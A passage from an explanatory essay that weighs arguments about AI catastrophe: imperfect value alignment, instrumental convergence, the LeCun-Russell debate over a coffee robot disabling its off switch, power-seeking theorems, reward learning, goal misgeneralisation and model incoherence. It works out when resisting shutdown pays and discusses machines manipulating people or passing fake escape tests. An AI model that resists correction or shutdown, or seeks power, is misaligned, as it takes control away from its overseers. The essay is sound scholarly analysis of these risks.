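Grace argues that even after long reflection, two people would probably not have exactly the same values, and one person might reach different conclusions depending on how the reflection went. Human values are therefore a region rather than a single point. If a machine's values fell inside that region, a future under its control would be no worse, on average, than one under another person's control. Some values outside the region are still safe given the right incentives. Even very bad people, for example, usually avoid doing anything too objectionable because it is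 not in their interests. Grace allows that this further group of values is probably smaller for a machine more capable than people.

Even if nobody can align a machine perfectly, an imperfectly aligned one might be close enough to avoid a catastrophe. Grace says it is unknown how close the alignment must be.

Grace also distinguishes leaving out a value from getting it slightly wrong, two errors that discussions of the subject often confuse. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent early writer on the dangers of AI, argued that value is fragile. If a machine had every human value except a dislike of boredom, it might fill the future with endless repetitions of one otherwise perfect moment. Grace replies that this example removes a value completely, so it is little evidence of what happens when a value is slightly off. By the same reasoning, human faces would be fragile because a face without a nose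 looks wrong. Yet programs that learn to generate faces from photographs hardly ever leave out the nose. A child drawing a face from memory might leave it out, just as a person listing human values from memory might forget boredom.

The recommender example supports her distinction. Suppose its designers include all four attributes in the objective but give diversity and well-being too little weight. The machine then maximises revenue + quality + w × (diversity + well-being), where the correct value of w is 1.

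| Weight w | Final state | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5, 5, 5, 5) | 20 |
| 0.9 | (5.26, 5.26, 4.73, 4.73) | 19.97 |
| 0.5 | (6.32, 6.32, 3.16, 3.16) | 18.97 |
| 0.1 | (7.04, 7.04, 0.70, 0.70) | 15.48 |
| 0 | (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.14 |

An error of 10 per cent in the weight barely lowers the designers' result, even though the machine optimises as hard as it can. With half the correct weight, the designers still do much better than the 16 they started with. They end up worse off only if the weight falls below one-seventh. The theorems of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply only to the last row, because they cover only objectives that leave out an attribute entirely.

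A small weight on human welfare in a machine's goal might also be enough to prevent extinction. A machine that controlled the resources of a solar system could keep humanity alive with a tiny fraction of them, and it might do so unless killing people served its goal better. People could still lose control of their future, which many would call a catastrophe.

*Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* (Jenner and Treutlein, 2022) accepts that some small errors are harmless. Suppose the machine's objective is never wrong by more than ε about the value of any state of the world. The state it chooses can be at most ε worse than it appears, and the best state can be at most ε better than it appears, so the machine loses at most 2ε by choosing the state that looks best.

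But this guarantee requires the error to be small in every state, including states nobody has seen. Jenner and Treutlein worry about an objective that is nearly perfect in simple situations that people can easily judge but goes wrong elsewhere. Training data comes mostly from familiar situations, and a powerful optimiser may well move beyond them.

The example of faces has the same weakness. A program that generates typical faces stays close to its training photographs, whereas an optimiser looks for whatever scores highest. In 2015, Anh Nguyen and colleagues produced images that people could not recognise but that neural networks confidently identified as familiar objects. Those networks had also learned from real photographs and did well on ordinary pictures. Grace's analogy therefore works better for a machine that imitates good behaviour than for one that searches for the highest score.

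Values that seem almost identical in daily life can also lead to very different outcomes. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* includes the example of classical and negative utilitarians. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while strict negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. The two groups have much in common, including their styles of thinking, and would agree about anaesthetics and most other practical questions. Pursued to the extreme, however, classical utilitarianism leads to a universe full of bliss, while strict negative utilitarianism leads to a universe with nobody in it.

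In Grace's distinction, this is an omission, because the negative utilitarian gives happiness a weight of zero. Someone who only watched how people behave in ordinary circumstances could easily miss it. But if human values themselves diverge this much, giving unlimited power to the wrong person would be as dangerous as giving it to a slightly faulty machine. Grace similarly says that anyone with this worry should be concerned about more general problems than AI.

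Grace expects the errors to shrink as developers train on more data. Marklund and colleagues doubt that any practical amount of data would be enough. The disagreement depends largely on how regular human preferences are. A program can learn about faces from a limited set of photographs because faces resemble one another, and a machine could learn values in the same way if people's preferences in familiar situations predict their preferences in strange ones well. Marklund and colleagues' main theorem assumes no such regularity, but neither side has measured how much exists.

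The task partly determines how strange the situations become. Grace observes that a machine has a reason to alter the world drastically only if it cares enough about the distant future. Someone who mainly wants to win a timed game of chess should not spend the time gathering resources to invest in better chess. Jenner and Treutlein expect people to ask for much more than that, such as preventing all diseases, which humanity has never managed to do. A machine that succeeded would have to find methods nobody has tried, and Jenner and Treutlein think most new ways of reaching such a difficult goal would include steps like acquiring resources or manipulating people.

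## Why a fixed goal could set a machine against people

If a machine started to seize resources or manipulate people, humans could limit the damage by stopping it in time. According to Premise 4, the machine would have reasons to prevent this and would be able to. The standard argument that it would have such reasons goes back to *The basic AI drives* (2008) by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro. He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems would tend to protect themselves, keep their goals unchanged and acquire resources, even if their goals were harmless. He called these tendencies "drives" and expected them in systems of any design unless the designers explicitly counteracted them.

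Bostrom finds the word "drive" misleading because it suggests an inner urge. Most people have good reasons to file a tax return, but we wouldn't say they have a drive to do it. His own version, the instrumental convergence thesis, doesn't depend on urges, only on a few things being useful for very different goals.

A machine whose only goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible has a reason to keep running, whether or not it values its own existence, because it can calculate more digits if it is still running tomorrow. It could also scatter copies of itself, so that losing one would matter less. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a later account on Omohundro's website, predicts that the machine would usually still protect the original, because it can be surer of its own commitment to the goal than of anyone else's.

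If somebody offered to change a machine's goal to counting grains of sand, the machine would have a reason to refuse, just as the jar machine had reason to keep its old instruction. Bostrom considers keeping a goal more fundamental than survival for software, because a machine loses little if an exact copy with the same goal replaces it.

Like the Riemann hypothesis machine, a machine with a different fixed goal could use energy and matter to build more computers. Bostrom argues that even a machine whose goal concerned only one small region of space could use resources from outside that region, for example to build defences around it. Such machines could come into conflict with people, who own many of these resources and might try to switch the machines off.

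These claims have exceptions, especially the one about goals. Bostrom suggests that an agent might adopt the goal of keeping its promises, and let others verify this, so that they would make deals with it. It might also delete part of a goal that took up too much storage and rarely affected its decisions. Self-Aware Systems describes a scenario in which criminal machines agree to add respect for the law to their goals to stay out of prison. People might therefore be able to bargain with a machine over its goal if they have something to offer it or threaten it with.

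### Conflict without a failed measure

In this argument, the harm comes from a conflict over resources and control, as when two wheat farmers fight over the same river. This is different from Goodhart's law, because the number of digits computed remains a good measure of progress on pi.

A more accurate objective would remove some of the conflict. Suppose that the machine's objective never differs from the true goal by more than ε in any state of the world, and that people want to replace it with the true goal. By the reasoning that Jenner and Treutlein applied to small errors, the machine would lose at most 2ε on its old objective if it accepted the correction. A machine with a nearly perfect objective would therefore have little reason to resist a better one. It could still have reason to resist shutdown, which could prevent everything it would otherwise have achieved, however good its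 objective was.

An objective that close to the true goal in every state would also account for the harm done by resisting shutdown. In practice, an objective may match what people want only in familiar situations, and a struggle over an off switch is not one of them. For example, a robot's owner wants coffee but may never have thought to tell the robot what it may do to someone who interrupts.

### LeCun, Russell and the coffee robot

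In September 2019, Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* that AI would have no wish to dominate anyone unless somebody built one in (LeCun 2019). They traced the human impulse to dominate to a survival instinct that evolution produced. They argued that AI has no such instinct because it did not evolve, and that intelligence alone doesn't create one.

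In a Facebook thread that *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces, Stuart Russell described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off before it finishes, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. Russell claimed that the robot will press the button however small the risk of shutdown, even with no hatred or survival instinct, and called this "a simple mathematical observation".

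To check this, suppose that the robot scores V for delivering the coffee and 0 otherwise, and that the chance of someone switching it off first is p. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected score is (1 − p)V. Suppose also that it can disable the switch for certain, at a cost of c points. It then scores V − c, so disabling the switch pays when

pV > c

| Score for the coffee (V) | Chance of shutdown (p) | Cost of disabling the switch (c) | Expected score if it leaves the switch alone | Expected score if it disables the switch |
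|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.5 | 9.9 | 9.5 |
| 10 | 20% | 0.5 | 8 | 9.5 |
| 10 | 20% | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.5 | 990 | 999.5 |

Russell's claim is correct for the top row, where the robot loses no points by disabling the switch. In the second row, a loss of half a point is enough to make the robot leave the switch alone. The last row has the same risk and the same half-point loss, but the robot disables the switch because the task is worth more.

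LeCun pointed out that the robot's reason to protect itself disappears once it has delivered the coffee, so the strength of that reason depends on how long the job lasts. If the robot has to fetch a single cup, a 1 per cent chance of shutdown reduces the expected delivery by a hundredth of a cup. But suppose it has to fetch a cup every day for 3,650 days, with a 1 per cent chance each day that someone switches it off for good. On average, it would deliver about 99 cups if it left the off switch alone and 3,650 if it disabled the switch.

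LeCun also thought that designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, and compared this to building cars without brakes. A penalty of 1,000 points for harming a person would stop a robot from harming anyone if it could earn only 10 points for its coffee. But c is the fewest points the robot can lose by disabling the switch, and a penalty for violence does not increase the loss from other methods. Zador unintentionally described one such method when he argued that an all-powerful robot would have no need to kill anybody, since it could put an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell answered that a robot nobody could switch off was one of the things he wanted to avoid.

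LeCun then mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and had later dropped time spent in the app as a criterion too. Russell took this as proof that capable people do put the wrong objective into a powerful system, while LeCun took it as proof that they correct the objective when they see the side effects. The episode is good evidence for Premise 1, but it doesn't support Premise 4, because the software did nothing to prevent the correction. Russell added, however, that a company built to maximise profit stands behind the system and keeps others from switching it off.

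Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, suggested that part of the disagreement was about how much risk to accept. LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of fixing any mismatch between a machine's objective and human values, but Russell would not be. *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun*, a later assessment on the Alignment Forum, doubts that the exchange changed many minds and complains that "confusion hangs thick in the air".

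Russell was right that a goal can lead a machine to resist, even without a built-in drive. But he was wrong to suggest that almost any goal would do so in almost any situation, because his example assumed that pressing the button took no effort or resources and carried no risk.

### How many goals favour staying on

Russell's robot has one goal in one situation. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), Turner, Smith and colleagues studied how common such goals are in Markov decision processes, the kind of artificial problem that Karwowski and colleagues also used.

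Suppose a robot can end up in three lasting states: switched off, in the kitchen or in the garden. It maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, so only where it ends up matters. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to these states. Being off gets the highest reward in two of them, so the robot avoids shutdown in the other four. With 1,000 lasting states, shutdown would be best for only one assignment in 1,000.

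The general proof starts with any reward function that makes shutdown the best outcome. Swapping the rewards it assigns to "off" and "kitchen" produces a reward function that makes the kitchen the best outcome. Each function that favours shutdown therefore has its own partner that favours staying on, so functions that favour shutdown can never outnumber those that favour staying on.

Turner and colleagues extend this reasoning to larger sets of options. They define the power of a state *s* as how well an agent can do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

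POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)]

Here V\* is the most reward the agent could collect from *s* onwards, and R(*s*) is the reward for starting in *s*, which the agent can't influence. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and E is the average over reward functions. If rewards are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, an agent that is switched off for good has a power of 1/2, while one that can choose between two places to stay has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two random rewards.

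One action may offer every pattern of possible futures that another does, with different states in the same roles. Under some further conditions, the action with more options then leads to at least as much power, and is at least as likely to be optimal, for most ways of rearranging the rewards among states. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions favour staying alive, even though most of them are unrelated to the game's usual score.

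The theorems assume a finite world, an agent that can observe all of it and an exactly optimal policy. The result about shutdown also assumes that the agent maximises only its long-run average reward. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that trained systems rarely behave optimally and that most real tasks involve hidden information, though they expect their main conclusions to generalise. Gaining power is also not always optimal, and in one of their examples the action that leads to more power is the best choice only a third of the time.

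In the model, the robot avoids shutdown by taking a route that doesn't end in the "off" state, and it has no person to overcome. Turner and colleagues conclude that such agents would generally stop people from deactivating them "if physically possible", but they write that nobody yet formally understands when power-seeking agents would disempower others. They explicitly deny having proved that superintelligent AI will seek power.

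### Does counting goals predict anything?

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, accepts the mathematics but doubts that it supports fears of catastrophe. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An argument for catastrophe has to show that machines would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently, not just that power would be useful to them. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly observe that a state can seek power without destroying its competitors, perhaps because it gives some weight to the welfare of their people.

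This objection weakens the argument as a whole more than it weakens Premise 4, which claims only that the machine would resist correction. Thorstad agrees that avoiding shutdown is an important part of the case. But having a reason to avoid shutdown makes a machine dangerous only if the machine is also doing something that people need to stop.

Thorstad has a more basic objection to counting reward functions. A person can help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. Most ways of rearranging the moral values of these four acts would favor something other than helping, but that is no reason to expect a reasonably decent person to hurt her. Designers don't pick reward functions at random either, so the argument should depend on which ones they are likely to produce.

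Turner and colleagues anticipate this point. They agree that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but say it may still be hard to find one that does not reward harmful power-seeking. Thorstad wants an argument that this is hard, and the theorems do not contain one. That argument has to come from the case for Premise 1 and from evidence about how training works.

Thorstad also constructs a case called Dreamland, which replaces the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states that the machine can never leave, where it only counts sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. He thinks this leaves Turner and colleagues with a dilemma. If a sophisticated machine would see that the sheep-counting states are all much alike, then the number of states is a poor guide to what it will do, and the argument about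 shutdown fails too. If it would go to Dreamland, people have a simple way to make it harmless.

Offering Dreamland as a remedy is the weaker half of the dilemma. Nothing can disturb Dreamland in the model, but a real machine counting sheep needs electricity, and somebody could unplug it, so it would have the same reason as the pi machine to guard its power supply. The other half is harder to answer, because whoever writes the model decides whether "off" is one state or a million.

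### Random desires

In *Instrumental divergence*, Gallow (2024) uses decision theory to ask what a perfectly rational superintelligence, Sia, would do if her desires were picked at random from all possible desires. He finds that she would be biased towards leaving less to chance, preserving her present desires and having more choices later. He finds no bias towards survival, self-improvement, better technology or more resources. The biases he does find are modest. With *n* options, a bias towards one means only that Sia picks it with a probability above 1/*n*.

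Gallow distinguishes what would be useful to have from what is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help him, but he doesn't try to become one because it would take a lot of time and he would probably fail. If Sia's only goal were to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to hoard resources would only delay the delivery.

A defender can reply that real goals are not random. People build machines to make money or cure diseases, and computers, funds and time help with both. Random desires over complete histories of the world have no such pattern, so results based on them may understate how often resources are worth having. Resources are also useful mainly in later decisions, and Gallow does find a bias towards having more choices later, although he warns that this is not the same as a bias towards power. But a defender who relies on the goals that people actually give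 machines can no longer rely on the vast number of strange goals a machine might have, and must again answer Thorstad's question about designers.

Some people also suggested to Gallow that power would cost a superintelligence less than it costs a person. He answers that a cost is something an agent does not want, so this is a claim about Sia's desires, which are supposed to be unknown. His answer seems right for the cost c in Russell's example, but it doesn't apply to the chance of failure, which depends partly on skill.

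### Whether a rational agent must keep its goal

Gallow supports the claim that a rational agent tends to preserve its goal, but Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) reject it in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*. They argue that an agent that gives up a goal has not failed to take the means to any goal it has. Suppose a man trains for a marathon until Tuesday, then loses all interest in running. He did what his goal required while he had it, and he isn't failing to pursue it now because he no longer has it. Instrumental rationality concerns the choice of means, so on this view it is not instrumentally irrational for him to change his ends.

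The best reply is that it depends on how the agent evaluates the future. In an online discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, one reader suggests that AI systems may judge every later moment by the values they have now. Such a machine rates a plan by the sum

V₀(s₁) + V₀(s₂) + V₀(s₃) + …

where V₀ stands for its present values and s₁, s₂ and so on are the future states of the world. If changing its values now would make those states worse according to V₀, then the change lowers the score of the plan at the moment when the machine decides. The marathon runner is different if he simply drifts out of his goal without ever choosing to. Another reader compares the machines people should fear to Gandhi, who wanted to avoid murder. Someone who cares about an outcome in that way would presumably refuse a drug that made him want to kill.

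This reply doesn't refute the claim about rationality, because a machine that cares only about the next moment could let its goal change without making a mistake. But Premise 4 needs only a prediction about the machines that people will build. If training produces machines that judge the future by their present values, they will have a reason to protect those values, whether or not rationality requires it.

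### From a reason to an ability

Zador raised a problem for the coffee robot that the calculation has so far ignored. People might retaliate, so an attempt to disable the switch could itself get the robot switched off. Let r be the chance that this happens. The attempt now pays when

(p − r)V > c

A robot gains nothing by resisting shutdown if the chance that resistance fails (r) is at least as large as the chance that people would otherwise shut it down (p), however valuable its task is. A robot with a 1 per cent chance of shutdown should leave the switch alone unless resistance would succeed more than 99 per cent of the time. But if there is a 90 per cent chance that people will replace it tomorrow, resistance can be worthwhile even if it fails 80 per cent of the time.

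People might therefore get a warning, because a weak machine that expects to be replaced soon has a reason to act against them and will probably fail. This makes it worth running experiments that test whether models resist replacement or shutdown. But a machine that expects to become more capable, and is in no immediate danger, does better to cooperate until r has fallen, as Bostrom's smile machine does.

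To resist, a machine needs much more than a reason. Turner and colleagues make a similar point about power, using a lottery as an example. Anyone could win the jackpot by buying the right ticket, but people who don't know which ticket to buy do not have the power to win. Similarly, a machine has to know that the switch exists, foresee that someone may use it and find a way to interfere, such as stealing a password or writing a persuasive message. It also has to keep succeeding, because people who find the switch disabled will try something else. If they make ten independent attempts to regain control, each with a 10 per cent chance of working, the machine has about a 35 per cent chance of defeating them all.

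LeCun also argued that people could stop a dangerous machine. Even the most intelligent machine, he said, has a physical body that people can attack, just as a virus can kill a person without being clever. He also claimed that a second machine designed only to stop the dangerous one would always win if it had similar computing resources, because specialists beat generalists. He offered no evidence that this holds for conflicts between machines. Bengio understood Russell to be worried that the guardian machines would carry weapons and could have faulty objectives too.

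Bostrom accepts that an agent has weaker reasons to gather resources if it lacks the technology to do so easily or faces rivals of similar power. His most alarming conclusions concern a *singleton*, an agent with no serious rivals or opposition, and his thesis about an agent's reasons for acting doesn't explain how a machine would become one.

Maier and colleagues describe another way resistance might develop, which doesn't require the machine to reason about its switch. They expect strong optimisation to favour systems that get round controls, because controls prevent some actions that would score well. They predict that systems will resist correction more, and sometimes in advance, as they become more able to undermine human oversight.

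Premise 4 assumes that the machine grows stronger relative to the people and other machines that guard it. If security and monitoring improve as fast as machines become more capable, r may never fall below p. The premise holds only if at least one machine with a harmful goal gets far enough ahead of its overseers that resistance would probably succeed, and people either miss the change or fail to act on it.

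## Does a trained machine pursue the goal it was given?

A machine has reasons to resist correction only if it has a goal and keeps pursuing it. Premise 5 is that the machines people are building will pursue their goals single-mindedly. The paperclip maker in the story is defined that way, but a language model learns its behaviour from text, human ratings and practice tasks, and has no line of code that specifies its goal.

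### Would an intelligent machine misread its instructions?

In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), Steven Pinker objects that the stories are self-contradictory because they require a machine clever enough to rewire human brains and foolish enough to make elementary mistakes about what people asked for. He thinks intelligence includes working out what a speaker means and balancing conflicting goals, so he argues that engineers could not build a highly intelligent machine and forget to include these abilities.

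Loosemore, in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014), criticises the story of a machine that sets out to maximise human pleasure and puts everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical linked to reward. The machine in this story knows that its makers would be horrified and that people often fail to say what they mean. Loosemore argues that an intelligent system would take the horror as a sign that its reasoning had gone wrong, unless it regarded that reasoning as infallible. A machine that dogmatic would make too many other mistakes to become powerful. Loosemore calls such scenarios "logically incoherent" and predicts that a machine with this design would notice the fault and modify itself to become more stable and probably safer.

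Bostrom replies, as he does with his smile machine, that a machine can understand an intention without acting on it. A chess player works out what her opponent wants and then tries to prevent it. In the dopamine story, the makers wanted one thing and wrote another, and the machine can describe both correctly. Loosemore is right that a machine with inconsistent beliefs would have a reason to fix them, but this mismatch doesn't make the machine's beliefs inconsistent.

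Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, adds that a machine already has a goal by the time it is clever enough to work out what people really value. Its programmers wrote that goal when neither they nor the machine understood those values well. They could tell the machine to adopt better values as soon as it could understand them, but they would have to write that instruction into the original goal, without the machine's help.

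Language models weaken this point about timing. A language model gains much of its understanding before the training that shapes how it behaves, because developers first train it to predict enormous amounts of text and only then train it to follow instructions. They can therefore reward the model for doing what the user meant and rely on it to know roughly what that covers, which they couldn't do if they had to define the goal in code.

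Pinker and Loosemore can fairly say that developers have not built a machine that takes instructions literally, like a genie. Bostrom's side can answer that models sometimes cheat at tasks they plainly understand. The two sides still disagree about whether training reliably makes a model act on what it understands.

The philosopher Steve Petersen gives a reason to hope that a trained machine would pursue the goal it was given. In *Superintelligence as Superethical* (2017), he argues that goals as complex as human ones are too abstract to program in advance, so a superintelligence would have to learn them. This would in effect require it to reason about its own final goals as well as how to reach them. Petersen thinks such a machine would also see that no sharp line separates one agent's goals from another's, and that its reasoning could therefore be ethical. If he is right, runaway pursuit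 of a goal is a problem for machines with simple, fixed goals, which are not the machines people most want to build.

The first half of Petersen's argument has held up, since developers do rely on learning to give models complex aims. The second half is more doubtful. Children pick up an accent without asking whether it is a good one, and a machine could pick up goals from examples in the same way. Which goals it learned would then depend on how training works.

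### What reward does to a machine

Textbooks define reinforcement learning as learning to maximise a numerical reward. If trained machines sought reward for its own sake, they would have a motive to seize the reward signal, as one of Bostrom's machines does. Alex Turner, who also led the work on power-seeking policies, denies that trained machines will generally seek reward in this way. His 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* deals with *policy-gradient* methods, a common family of training techniques that use reward to make some actions more likely.

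Suppose that a robot can put a piece of rubbish in the bin or leave it on the floor. A single number inside it, z, sets how strongly it leans towards the bin, and it chooses the bin with probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Whenever it uses the bin, the trainer presses a button that gives it a reward of R, and the simplest training rule replaces z with

z + ηR(1 − p)

where η sets the size of each step. If η and R are both 1 and z starts at 0, the probability that the robot uses the bin rises from 50 per cent to 62 per cent after one reward and 71 per cent after two.

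The reward appears in the rule that changes the robot during training, but not in the formula the robot uses to choose its actions. After training, the trainer can remove the button and the robot will keep using the bin.

A real network has billions of numbers in place of z, and the update strengthens whatever processing led to the rewarded action. Turner expects this to be mostly processing about rubbish, because the robot was dealing with rubbish at the time. He compares it to eating pizza with friends, where the pleasure reinforces thoughts such as "the pizza shop is nearby". A person would learn to chase the pleasure itself mainly if they were already thinking about it. Turner calls a machine a *reward optimizer* only if it reliably prefers the reward to the completed task when it can have only one.

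Training selects for machines that collect a lot of reward, but Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for everything that goes along with reward. If a machine gets a reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then machines that seek reward, the goal or red objects will all do equally well. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but few people make that their purpose in life.

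Turner also uses instrumental reasoning to argue against the idea that machines will seize their reward. A robot that cares about tidy rooms has a reason not to press its own reward button, because it would see that doing so would train it to press buttons and neglect the rubbish. But in a note to the essay, his colleague Quintin Pope says the robot would probably still want control of the button, so that nobody could use it to change the robot's values. This leads to the conflict in Premise 4 even though the robot has no desire for reward.

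Turner accepts that AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal reward maximiser, would kill everyone and then seize its reward, but he doesn't think real training leads towards anything like it. A learning method is typically guaranteed to find the reward-maximising policy only if the machine tries every option again and again, and a machine that did this in the real world would soon destroy itself.

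As Turner himself pointed out, the essay does not analyse what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a language model, which is now the most important case. Such a model has already been trained on a great deal of text about reward, so it may already contain thoughts about reward that reinforcement learning can strengthen. Partly for this reason, Turner has since said that he considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce it spontaneously. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the pseudonymous writer gwern disagrees more fundamentally and holds that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do produce systems that optimise reward.

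The evidence for Premise 2 does not depend on who is right, because in the experiments by Gao and colleagues the training process did the optimising, whatever the model itself was aiming at. If Turner is right, however, the fact that designers rewarded a machine for something does not show that it will go to any lengths to get more of it.

### The right reward and the wrong goal

A machine can also learn the wrong goal when the reward is right. Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), using the platform game CoinRun. The player has to get past monsters and pits to reach a coin, which ends the level. The researchers rewarded the agent only for reaching the coin, and during training they always put it at the far right of the level.

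They then moved the coin. The agent still dodged the monsters and jumped the pits, but it often ran past the coin to the right-hand end. This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system remains competent in a new situation but pursues something that matched the intended goal only during training.

The reward was specified correctly, since the agent received it only for getting the coin. But the training levels did not distinguish "get the coin" from "go right", and the agent learned something closer to "go right". It made this mistake less often when the researchers put the coin elsewhere in some of the training levels, but they could do this only because they knew which two goals to separate. "Go right" may also have been a habit rather than a goal, and nothing in the experiment suggests that the agent would have overcome a new kind of obstacle to keep going right.

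Maier and colleagues argue that some failure of this kind is unavoidable. They criticise what they call the *Objective Satisfaction Assumption*, the belief that training produces a model that actually satisfies its objective. They divide the shortfall between the trained model and the best possible one into three errors:

shortfall = approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error

Approximation error comes from the network's limited size, estimation error from training on a finite sample of situations, and optimisation error from stopping the search early.

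Only estimation error changes what the model is learning to do. The CoinRun levels amounted to a different objective from the one the researchers intended, and far more ways of playing work on those levels than on every possible level. Maier and colleagues add that neural networks tend to learn simple patterns, so they often learn a shortcut like "go right" more easily than the intended rule. They expect such mistakes to persist as models and datasets grow.

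They conclude that a trained model almost certainly fails to satisfy its objective. By that standard, a chess program that misses the best move once in a million games also fails, so the conclusion alone is not very alarming. How the errors are spread matters more. An average shortfall of 0.1 per cent could mean that the model does everything very slightly worse than it should, or that it is perfect in 999 situations out of 1,000 and fails completely in the other one. The second pattern would be dangerous if the machine had far more power in that rare situation than it ever had in training, but the mathematics does not establish which pattern a real model will have.

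### Two readings of the paperclip story

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped to popularise the story of the paperclip maker, has since said that he meant it to be about a machine that ends up with a different goal from the one people tried to give it. The goal looks completely arbitrary to them. For example, the machine might value tiny molecular shapes that happen to look like paperclips. Most people instead take the story to be about a badly chosen goal, where somebody asks for paperclips, forgets to mention everything else, and gets what he asked for. The online forum LessWrong now calls Yudkowsky's machine a "squiggle maximizer", a name less likely to suggest that somebody asked for what it makes.

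Researchers call the first kind of failure *outer misalignment*. The training objective differs from what people want, as in the glassworks case. The second kind is *inner misalignment*, where the trained model's goal differs from the training objective. CoinRun is a small example. Bostrom's 2003 paper fits either kind, because he never says what mistake the programmers made, but his machine that makes people smile clearly has the goal it was given.

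*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, relies on the second reading. The book argues that developers grow AI systems more than they design them, and do not get what they train for. It mainly compares training to natural selection, which gave people a taste for sweet food because sweetness went along with energy. People later invented sucralose, which is sweet but provides almost no energy. Someone who knew only what evolution had selected for could hardly have predicted this. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a powerful AI to end up with similarly strange preferences, which fit its training well enough until it has new ways to satisfy them. They think almost none of these preferences would be best satisfied by a world with people in it.

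Turner uses the same fact about evolution to argue that a trained machine probably won't pursue its reward, while they use it to argue that the machine won't pursue what its makers wanted either. Both claims can be true. If they are, the popular version of the story is wrong, because no machine will pursue a flawed objective exactly as written. Choosing a better objective would then help less than people hope. Goodhart's law could still apply to what the machine had learned, since "go right" is a proxy for reaching the coin and it failed under conditions unlike those in training, as proxies do in extremal cases of Goodhart's law.

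The comparison with evolution is limited because evolution could not correct people as they grew up, whereas developers can test a model repeatedly and train it on the behaviour they see. A model is also first trained on human writing, which gives it human concepts to learn with.

Another reply to the book, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, accepts that alien motives, and even human ones with small flaws, would be a problem in the kind of machine that Yudkowsky and Soares describe. But it argues that developers should aim for a machine that follows instructions safely, which leaves more room for error. The most important requirement is that the machine turn down opportunities to go rogue. A machine with a strange taste for squiggles would do little harm if it reliably refused to seize a factory to make them.

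But refusing also has to come from training. Developers can offer a model many fake opportunities to escape or seize control and train it to decline them, but they can't safely offer it a real one. A model might learn to refuse only when an opportunity looks like a test, just as the CoinRun agent learned to go right. Still, refusing is much simpler to learn than the whole of human values.

### Do models fail in a consistent way?

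Both readings of the story describe a machine that pursues something steadily. The AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein suggested in 2023 that more intelligent beings tend to be more of a "hot mess", whose behaviour is harder to explain by any single goal. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), which he also worked on, tested this idea by checking whether AI models repeat the same mistake or make a different one each time.

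The researchers generally gave each model the same task at least 30 times, and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far a model's typical behaviour is from the right answer, and variance is how much its attempts differ from one another. A model's *error-incoherence* is the share of its error that comes from variance. It is 0 for a model that gives the same wrong answer every time and 1 for a model whose mistakes follow no pattern.

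They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which goes up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included answering multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, fixing faults in real software, and answering questions that test for worrying attitudes, such as a wish to survive.

The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the less consistent their mistakes became. Hard questions usually need more reasoning, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate as the short ones, but their errors were much less consistent.

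The researchers took 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in proportion to group size, while the bias stayed the same. A machine that acts in the world can rarely combine attempts this way, because it can't undo its first attempt before making a second.

The effect of a model's size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and slightly less consistent ones on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, so their aim at the right point improved faster than their reliability in reaching it.

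Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but starts reading French poetry, and the reactor melts down.

### What the incoherence measure leaves out

In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a 2026 critique, the LessWrong writer RobertM objects that the measure has little to do with whether a machine is dangerous. For example, suppose that a model's code passes a certain test in the software tasks with probability p. Its error on that test is 1 − p, which divides into a squared bias of (1 − p)² and a variance of p(1 − p). The error-incoherence, which is the variance divided by the error, is therefore p.

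| Attempts that pass the test | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 10% |
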